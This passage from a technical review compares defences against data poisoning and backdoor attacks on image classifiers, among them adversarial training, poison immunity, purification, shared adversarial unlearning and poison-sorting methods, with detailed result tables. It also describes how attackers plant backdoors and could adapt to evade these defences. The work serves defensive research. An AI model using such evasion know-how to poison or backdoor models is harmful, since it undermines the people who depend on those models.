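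Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipates their defence and includes its noise when making the poison. The attack's success rate against the defended network rose from 21.52% to about 31%. They conclude that such attacks can't succeed, because the differences lie within the margin of error. But with standard errors of 8 to 9 points, the experiment can't rule out a real gain of 10 points or more.

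Neither paper reports a result for ordinary adversarial training against Sleeper Agent. Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training against the original form of gradient matching, which targets a single picture, with a poison bound of 16/255. It reduced successful attacks from 15 to 12 out of 20, but with only 20 datasets, that difference is weak evidence of any effect. Clean accuracy fell from 93.50% to 92.03%, a small loss that suggests a training radius well below 4/255. Friendly noise with two-valued noise stopped all 20 attacks at 91.52% accuracy, in less than a quarter of the time adversarial training took.

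In 2024, Yu and colleagues ran the closest test to a repeat of the original. They restricted eight attacks, including Sleeper Agent, to a trigger of 16/255. Sleeper Agent then succeeded 61% of the time without a defence and at most 15% with adversarial training at 8/255. The rate with adversarial training is much lower than the 52.83% in the original test, but the training radius was twice as large, and the trigger was faint enough for the search to work against it directly.

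Incompatibility clustering, another defence that cleans the training data, also works against Sleeper Agent. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) trained a new model on the cleaned data with the attacker's own training set-up, and the defence remained effective.

### Purification, and newer attacks

More recent defences try to remove the poison from the images before training. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses generative models, which have learned what natural images look like, to shift each training image slightly towards a more natural one. Against gradient matching with a poison bound of 8/255, one version reduced attack success from 44% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.84% to 92.98%.

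Sleeper Agent normally uses twice that bound, and purifying stronger poison lowers clean accuracy more. Against Narcissus, a backdoor attack with a faint trigger, the same version reduced average attack success from 83.63% to 7.35% at a bound of 16/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.67% to 85.61%. Purifying only the most suspicious images kept clean accuracy at 90.52% and reduced attack success to 5.74%, after an extensive search for good settings.

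*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds each image from a fixed set of 512 learned building blocks, which are too coarse to reproduce a faint perturbation. Gradient matching then failed completely, with clean accuracy at 92.80%. JPEG compression also stopped the attack, with clean accuracy at 90.00%. Purification likely has an advantage over adversarial training against Sleeper Agent, but this is unmeasured because neither of the two purification studies tests that attack or includes adversarial training as a comparison.

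Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, generated new pictures suited to the attack instead of altering existing ones. With only 50 poisoned pictures, this raised the attack's success rate from 29.11% to 47.71%. They tested seven defences, which did not include adversarial training. Spectral signatures again did best and left the attack with a 16.21% success rate, at 90.13% clean accuracy.

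*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) builds directly on Sleeper Agent and outperforms it, most clearly on CIFAR-100 at a poison bound of 8/255. *Silent Killer* (2023) outperforms Sleeper Agent when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. Silent Killer had a success rate of 91.16% against DP-SGD, which had nearly stopped Sleeper Agent. The two experiments probably used very different settings, since DP-SGD lowered clean accuracy by 22 points in the earlier one and not at all in the later one.

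Papers from 2026 mainly use Sleeper Agent as an older point of comparison, if they mention it at all. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a success rate of 61.3% for an attack it calls SAA, apparently Sleeper Agent, and 100% for its own attack with the same number of poisoned images. *SAGE* (2026), a data-cleaning defence from October, was tested against Narcissus and three other recent clean-label attacks. It kept clean accuracy above 92%, but one of the attacks still succeeded 46.2% of the time. Clean-label backdoors remain a problem for current defences, and little is known about how well adversarial training would work against the newest ones.

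### When the lost accuracy is worth it

Souri and colleagues don't work out when adversarial training pays for itself, but their figures make a rough calculation possible. Suppose the training data are poisoned, and let q be the share of all inputs that are patched pictures from the attacked class. On the other inputs, the defence causes 3.68 extra errors per hundred. On the patched ones, it prevents 32.44 attacks per hundred. If an error chosen by the attacker is w times as bad as an ordinary error, the defence breaks even when:

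3.68 · (1 − q) = 32.44 · w · q

so that q = 3.68 / (3.68 + 32.44 · w).

With w = 1, q is 10.2%. In a stream like CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the pictures, so even with the patch on every picture of the attacked class, the defence wouldn't quite break even. With w = 100, q falls to 0.11%, or about one input in 900.

The table repeats the calculation for other defences, each compared with the undefended network from the same experiment.

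| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success removed (points) | Break-even share, w = 1 | Break-even share, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 3.68 | 32.44 | 10.2% | 0.11% |
| Spectral signatures | 2.37 | 48.10 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| DP-SGD | 22.31 | 72.13 | 23.6% | 0.31% |
| EPIC, 200 passes | 6.14 | 66.99 | 8.4% | 0.09% |
| Friendly noise, two-valued | 1.80 | 61.96 | 2.8% | 0.03% |

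A defence with a low break-even share is worth using even against rare attacks, but it may not be the best one when attacks are common. With w = 100, DP-SGD is better than spectral signatures once more than about 0.8% of inputs carry the patch, because it stops more attacks. Adversarial training is worse than spectral signatures at every share and weight, because it stops fewer attacks and loses more clean accuracy.

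The calculation slightly favours the defence because it counts every prevented attack as a correct answer. If the network classified those pictures at its usual clean accuracy of 88.63%, the break-even share at w = 1 would rise to 11.3%. At w = 100 the correction is negligible, because an ordinary error is then far less harmful than the one the attacker wanted.

A more important assumption is that the data are poisoned at all. The defender loses the 3.7 points of accuracy whether or not they are. If there is a one in twenty chance that someone has planted this backdoor, the share of patched inputs needed after a successful poisoning to justify that loss is twenty times as high, or about 2.3% at w = 100.

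An average success rate also doesn't describe the risk from an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries against the adversarially trained network. They aren't independent, because the attack works almost every time for some pairs of classes and rarely for others. An attacker who can test poison on their own networks could choose a pair for which it works.

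## Adversarial training adapted to poisoned data

Ordinary adversarial training changes each training picture so that the model misclassifies it. Gradient matching and Sleeper Agent alter pictures that the model still classifies correctly, but learning from them makes it misclassify other pictures. Geiping and colleagues designed a defence called poison immunity around this difference. It simulates a poisoning attack throughout training and teaches the model the correct labels anyway. Later methods use adversarial examples more selectively, either to repair a trained model or to identify suspicious training pictures.

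### Simulated poison in every batch

For each batch of training pictures, the program does the following:

1. It puts each picture at random into a poison group, with probability s, or into a target group.
2. It finds the most common label in the poison group and gives that label to all the targets as a false label.
3. It alters the pictures in the poison group slightly, so that learning from them would push the model towards the false labels.
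4. It puts the two groups back together, restores the correct labels and updates the model.

With s = 0.75 and a batch of 128, about 96 pictures go into the poison group and 32 become targets. Suppose cats are the most common class among the 96. Gradient matching then alters the 96 pictures until their average gradient, computed with correct labels, points in the same direction as the gradient of the 32 targets, all labelled "cat". If each target had a random false label, the targets' gradients would largely cancel out.

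In symbols, with P for the poison group, T for the target group, y for correct labels and y_f for the false label, the search looks for:

δ* = arg min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x_T, y_f, θ(x_P + δ))

where θ(x_P + δ) stands for the parameters that training on the altered pictures would produce. The update then lowers:

L(x_P + δ*, y_P, θ) + L(x_T, y_T, θ)

Ordinary adversarial training requires the model to keep the same prediction everywhere in a box around every picture. Poison immunity requires only that the model still predict correctly on other pictures after training on altered ones. This weaker requirement may be why poison immunity reduces accuracy less.

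The defender doesn't know which picture or patch the attacker will use, so the defender uses training pictures as stand-ins. But the defender can attack the actual model at its current stage of training, while a real attacker has to work on a surrogate. Five search steps per batch were therefore enough, compared with about 250 in the original gradient matching attack. Any other method of making poison can replace gradient matching in step 3.

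The simulation still slows training considerably. Training a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 took 4 hours and 14 minutes with poison immunity and 16 minutes without it.

### Results against bounded poison

Geiping and colleagues tested poison immunity with s = 0.75 on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Most of the attacks in the table try to make the model misclassify one specific picture. Bullseye Polytope is a feature-collision attack that alters training pictures until the network's internal activity for them surrounds its activity for the target picture. For Hidden Trigger, the success rate is an average over 1,000 patched pictures per trial.

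| Attack | Layers the victim trains | Success, no defence (%) | Success, defended (%) | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy, defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90.00 | 0.00 | 92.01 | 88.32 |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.50 | 10.00 | 86.11 | 81.34 |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, fine-tuning | 80.00 | 0.00 | 91.93 | 88.49 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 100.00 | 10.00 | 91.97 | 88.64 |
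| Hidden Trigger | Last only | 55.59 | 24.78 | 86.07 | 86.44 |

In each row, the defence simulated the same kind of attack the attacker used. Against Hidden Trigger, simulating gradient matching instead worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate to 3.32% at 87.94% clean accuracy. The researchers compare this to a finding by Mądry and colleagues that training against the strongest test-time attack also protects against weaker ones. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can therefore reasonably simulate gradient matching.

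Each attack success rate comes from about 20 trials, except the MetaPoison result, which comes from ten. If an attack on a single picture fails in all 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. In the test of Bullseye Polytope on the last layer, the attack succeeded once (5%) against ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 and twice (10%) against poison immunity, a difference of only one success. Clean accuracy differed much more clearly, at 77.80% with ordinary adversarial training and 88.64% with poison immunity.

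The share of pictures in the poison group, s, has a large effect. With s = 0.25, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 90% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.24%. With s = 0.5, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, and clean accuracy was 89.83%. Most of the protection therefore came with the last point or so of lost accuracy.

Filters did even better in that test. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both stopped the attack completely, with clean accuracy of 92.09% and 91.34%, and took less than ten minutes, compared with 40 for poison immunity. The test favours filters because the poisoned pictures cluster around one target inside the network, and spectral signatures was also given their exact number. With training from scratch, the researchers report that poison immunity protected much better than filters against gradient matching and gave a better trade-off than ordinary adversarial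 training.

Poison immunity still gave some protection when the attacker altered all 5,000 pictures of a class to change the prediction for a single picture, although the attack succeeded more often with more poison. Much of the protection stays in the network's earlier layers. When the researchers trained a base model with poison immunity and then retrained only its last layer on poisoned data in the ordinary way, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials, at 88.66% clean accuracy. An organisation that publishes pre-trained models could do the compute-intensive training once for all its users.

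Plots of the network's internal activity suggest how the defence works. In an undefended network, poisoned pictures gather around the target and keep their own label, which causes the network to put the target in their class. The defended network instead assigns the poisoned pictures close to the target to the target's class, as if they were mislabelled pictures from that class.

### An attacker who trains with the defence

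Geiping and colleagues let the attacker train the surrogate with the same defence and settings as the victim, to make sure that the defence does more than create a mismatch between the two models. When the victim retrained only part of a pre-trained model, the attacker had the exact defended model. The results above come from this adaptive attack wherever possible. MetaPoison is an exception because the researchers downloaded that poison ready-made.

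Running the simulated poisoning while preparing the real poison weakened the attack, because the extra perturbations gave the attacker less useful gradients.

An attack that retrains its surrogate, as Sleeper Agent does, should face this kind of test. Retraining helps the attacker only to the extent that it matches how the victim will train. If the attacker retrains four times in the ordinary way but the victim trains adversarially, none of the four retrained surrogates will match the victim. The attacker can instead retrain with the defender's routine. With poison immunity, the initial training and four retrainings would take about 21 hours on the GPU used in these experiments, which is not much of an obstacle.

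Geiping and colleagues tested a weaker attacker than this, who trained a defended surrogate but didn't retrain it on the poison. They also didn't test poison immunity against Sleeper Agent. Sleeper Agent uses gradient matching, so the defence simulates a similar attack, but the results for single pictures may not carry over to a patch that works on a whole class.

An attacker can also adapt to ordinary adversarial training. In an appendix, Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker can overcome it at small training radii by adding adversarial noise to the pictures while preparing the poison. They found that this helps only when the training radius is smaller than the poison bound, but they give no figures. The radius was smaller than the bound in the test against Sleeper Agent, so the success rate there probably understates what an informed attacker could achieve.

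### Patches pasted from other images

Simulating an attack is harder when the training pictures contain a patch, because searching for the worst possible patch works poorly. Geiping and colleagues tested several substitutes for this search on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a 4 by 4 patch on pictures from one class, which made up 5% of the training set. The patch was either a small Firefox logo or black, white and coloured noise. The table shows clean accuracy with the noise patch. Clean accuracy with the logo differed by less than one point.

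| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Success, noise patch (%) | Success, logo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.77 | 69.89 | 79.68 |
| Paste random noise patches | 92.00 | 29.77 | 66.06 |
| Search for the worst patch | 91.77 | 62.70 | 79.86 |
| Paste patches from other images | 91.41 | 25.80 | 25.62 |
| Spectral signatures | 77.31 | 68.62 | 83.93 |
| DP-SGD | 69.33 | 50.24 | 94.40 |

Pasting in patches from other training images worked best. Each patch was 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, and the label was changed to match the mixture. This is the same as CutMix, an established data augmentation method. Training took no longer than usual and clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the model still assigned a quarter of triggered images to the attacker's class.

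Random noise patches protected well only against the noise-patch trigger, so a defender who guesses the wrong style of trigger gains little from them. Searching for the worst patch took about six hours and hardly helped. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the search may have used the wrong objective, or that it should also have covered the patch's position and shape.

CutMix did much worse in a later study. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, used it for ten passes through the data to repair CIFAR-10 models that already had a backdoor. The average success rate of five attacks fell only from 88.36% to 78.48%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 80.57%. CutMix may be better at keeping a network from learning a trigger than at removing one it has already learned. The attacks also differed. Most of those in the later study used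 false labels, which tie the trigger to the target class more strongly.

Neither study tested CutMix against hidden-trigger poison, where the training images contain no patch for CutMix to imitate. Mixup, a related method, gave only modest protection against Sleeper Agent.

### Repairing a model with shared adversarial examples

A defender who receives a model that someone else has trained can only repair it. One way is adversarial training on a small set of clean images, but this lowers accuracy. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces this drop by training on only some of the adversarial examples.

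They start from two copies of the backdoored model, keep one unchanged and repair the other. If a triggered picture still fools the repaired copy, both copies assign it to the attacker's class. Adversarial examples that mislead only the repaired copy, or that lead the two copies to different wrong classes, can't be working triggers, so the defender can ignore them. When the original backdoor works on every picture and the trigger lies within the search bound, this gives:

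attack success ≤ error on shared adversarial examples ≤ error on all adversarial examples

The search looks for a perturbation that misleads both copies in the same way. If w is the wrong class that the backdoored copy chooses, and p_w is the probability that the repaired copy gives to w, training then adds the loss:

−log(1 − p_w)

This loss is 2.30 when p_w is 0.9 and 0.11 when p_w is 0.1. It trains the repaired copy to avoid one wrong answer without requiring the right one, which is easier to learn than the usual adversarial objective. An ordinary loss on the clean pictures maintains accuracy.

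The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (51/255), several times the usual training radius. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, a repair using 2,500 clean images reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 96.91% to 2.51%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.04% to 90.41%. The best of the six other defences, i-BAU, left an average attack success rate of 15.32% and clean accuracy of 88.87%.

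Wei and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary adversarial training in the same role, using Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. These are averages over three attacks:

| Search | Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared examples | Away from the shared wrong class | 51.1 | 0.3 |
| Shared examples | Ordinary adversarial loss | 37.4 | 0.7 |
| Any adversarial example | Away from the shared wrong class | 52.9 | 55.5 |
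| Any adversarial example | Ordinary adversarial loss | 46.6 | 18.1 |

The undefended models had about 56% clean accuracy. The shared search removes the backdoor, and the gentler loss preserves the accuracy.

The repaired model can still misclassify triggered pictures when the attack success rate is low. On CIFAR-10, it classified 79.69% of them correctly. On Tiny ImageNet with a blended trigger, it assigned the attacker's chosen class to only 0.06% of triggered pictures, but the trigger still often caused errors. The model classified 25.27% of these pictures correctly, about half its clean accuracy.

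The repair also depends on having enough clean pictures, as these results on CIFAR-10 show.

| Clean pictures | Clean accuracy, patch backdoor (%) | Attack success, patch (%) | Clean accuracy, blended backdoor (%) | Attack success, blended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90.24 | 1.30 | 91.09 | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 89.24 | 1.31 | 88.82 | 2.53 |
| 500 | 83.04 | 2.17 | 87.71 | 5.41 |
| 50 | 67.86 | 1.41 | 73.95 | 11.62 |
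| 10 | 51.43 | 14.38 | 43.54 | 0.00 |

The repair still works well with 1,000 pictures, equal to 2% of the training set. With 50, it mostly removes the backdoor, but the model also loses much of its usefulness.

The repair failed against one attack, WaNet, which still succeeded 85.75% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the trigger. Its largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, against 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where the repair worked. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the repair often works on triggers larger than the search bound, even though the guarantee doesn't cover them. It removed the BadNets backdoor on both datasets, although that attack's white patch usually changes pixels by far more than 0.2. It also stopped WaNet on Tiny ImageNet when the network was a VGG19 instead of a PreActResNet-18.

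The method starts from a finished model, so the procedure is the same however the attacker planted the backdoor. It might therefore work against Sleeper Agent, though all seven attacks in the study put the trigger itself into the training pictures.

### Removing robust poison before adversarial training

A defender without clean pictures can use adversarial perturbations to sort the training data. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) combine this sorting with adversarial training in three stages. They first train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 passes. They then attack every training picture with five search steps within a bound of 2/255 and discard the pictures whose prediction is hard to change. Finally, they train a new model adversarially on the remaining pictures, with a bound of 8/255.

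A patch ties a picture so firmly to the target class that a small perturbation can't change the prediction, so the sorting step detects it. A faint pattern over the whole picture is easier to disturb, so the sorting step misses it, but adversarial training can suppress it. Each step therefore handles the type of trigger that the other misses, as these results on CIFAR-10 show. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data, or 5% in the clean-label attack.

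| Attack | Poison left after sorting (% of remaining data) | Success, adversarial training alone (%) | Success, all three stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13 | 100.00 | 1.26 |
| Trojan patch | 0.06 | 100.00 | 1.44 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.00 | 99.97 | 0.59 |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.32 | 99.83 | 6.88 |
| Blended pattern | 10.04 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| SSBA (a separate faint pattern for each picture) | 10.49 | 7.57 | 4.94 |
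| WaNet | 11.52 | 3.61 | 3.31 |

With adversarial training alone, the average attack success rate was 59.19%, but no single attack came near that figure because the defence either failed completely or worked well. These results confirm, with other attacks, the difference between patches and whole-image patterns that led Gao and colleagues to develop composite adversarial training.

The three stages reduced the average attack success rate to 3.00%. Clean accuracy was 82.90%, compared with 83.42% for adversarial training alone. The sort makes adversarial training far more reliable but doesn't recover the clean accuracy lost to it. Four other defences that need no clean pictures kept average accuracy between 88% and 91%, but each let at least one attack succeed more than 55% of the time. The adversarially trained model also has a robust accuracy of about 47% against ordinary adversarial examples,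 and a defender may want that resistance anyway.

The last stage matters even when the sort has found nearly all the poison. For the input-aware attack, poison made up only 0.32% of the sorted data, but ordinary training on that data still gave the attack a 99.93% success rate. Adversarial training on the same data cut the rate to 6.88%. Zhao and Wressnegger also found that adversarial training alone resists patches better when the attacker poisons few pictures. This supports the idea that the amount of poison is one reason Weng and colleagues' findings conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, though these patches mostly came with false labels.

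The method has trouble with very heavy poisoning. When WaNet poisoned 20% of the data, clean accuracy fell to 72.17% and the attack still succeeded 14.28% of the time. The attacker had altered about 60% of the training set, including WaNet's randomly warped pictures.

### Sorting and relabelling without adversarial training

If the sort finds all the poisoned pictures, the defender can train the final model in the ordinary way and avoid most of the loss in accuracy. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (AAAI 2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues start with a model trained on all the data, run PGD on each training picture and count the steps until the prediction changes. Poisoned pictures take more steps, and their new predicted class is the true class in at least 40% of cases for each of six attacks. This is probably because the perturbation disables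 the trigger, so the network relies on the rest of the picture.

Their defence, AIBD, treats the most resistant pictures as poison and gives them these new labels. It starts by relabelling 20% of the data, then lowers that share by 2 percentage points at a time until the retrained model's accuracy stops improving. It needs no clean pictures for training, but the defender needs some data to measure accuracy reliably.

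On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, AIBD reduced average attack success from 99.73% to 0.33% and clean accuracy from 87.02% to 85.31%. On unpoisoned data, it lowered accuracy by about one point. Assigning random labels to the suspicious pictures gave 83.24% accuracy and 1.26% attack success, so most of the protection came from finding the poison and breaking its link with the target class.

AdvrBD, a method by Pu and colleagues, also relies on the observation that a model's predictions on poisoned pictures are hard to change by perturbation. It first selects a few pictures whose predictions change easily, since these are probably clean. It then makes the backdoored model unlearn them while still learning from the rest. After several rounds, the model can do little except recognise the trigger. Almost all the training pictures it now gets wrong are clean, and the defender trains a new model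 on those. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 88.36% to 0.53%, and accuracy fell from 87.12% to 85.14%. On Imagenette, which has fewer than 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell from 94.14% to 70.20%.

These studies disagree about faint triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger found that blended and WaNet poison was as easy to perturb as clean pictures, so their sort removed almost none of it. Yin and colleagues found that both kinds took more steps to perturb than clean pictures, and AIBD identified 97% of the blended poison. The results may differ partly because some of the networks had learned the triggers more firmly. A weakly learned backdoor is less of a threat, but its poison is harder to find. Yin and colleagues trained without random crops and flips because these would weaken the backdoors, and Pu and colleagues used a blend ratio of 0.2,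 twice that of Zhao and Wressnegger. AIBD also worked less well when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data.

Clean-label poison raises another problem for AIBD, which always relabels a picture with a different class from the one the backdoored model first gave it. If the original label was correct and the model had learned it, the new label must be wrong. Sleeper Agent is harder for all three sorting methods, because its poisoned pictures have correct labels and contain no trigger that could make them unusually resistant. None of the three studies tested it. Zhao and Wressnegger's method would at least train adversarially on any remaining poison, while the other two would train on it normally.

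Pu and colleagues tested three attacks that they describe as adaptive, and AdvrBD held their success rates close to zero. But other researchers had designed those attacks against earlier detectors, so this was a weaker test than letting the attacker train with the defence. An attacker who knew about the sorting could choose triggers that small perturbations disturb as easily as they disturb clean pictures. The blended pattern at a ratio of 0.1 already came close to this in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time after ordinary training on their sorted data.
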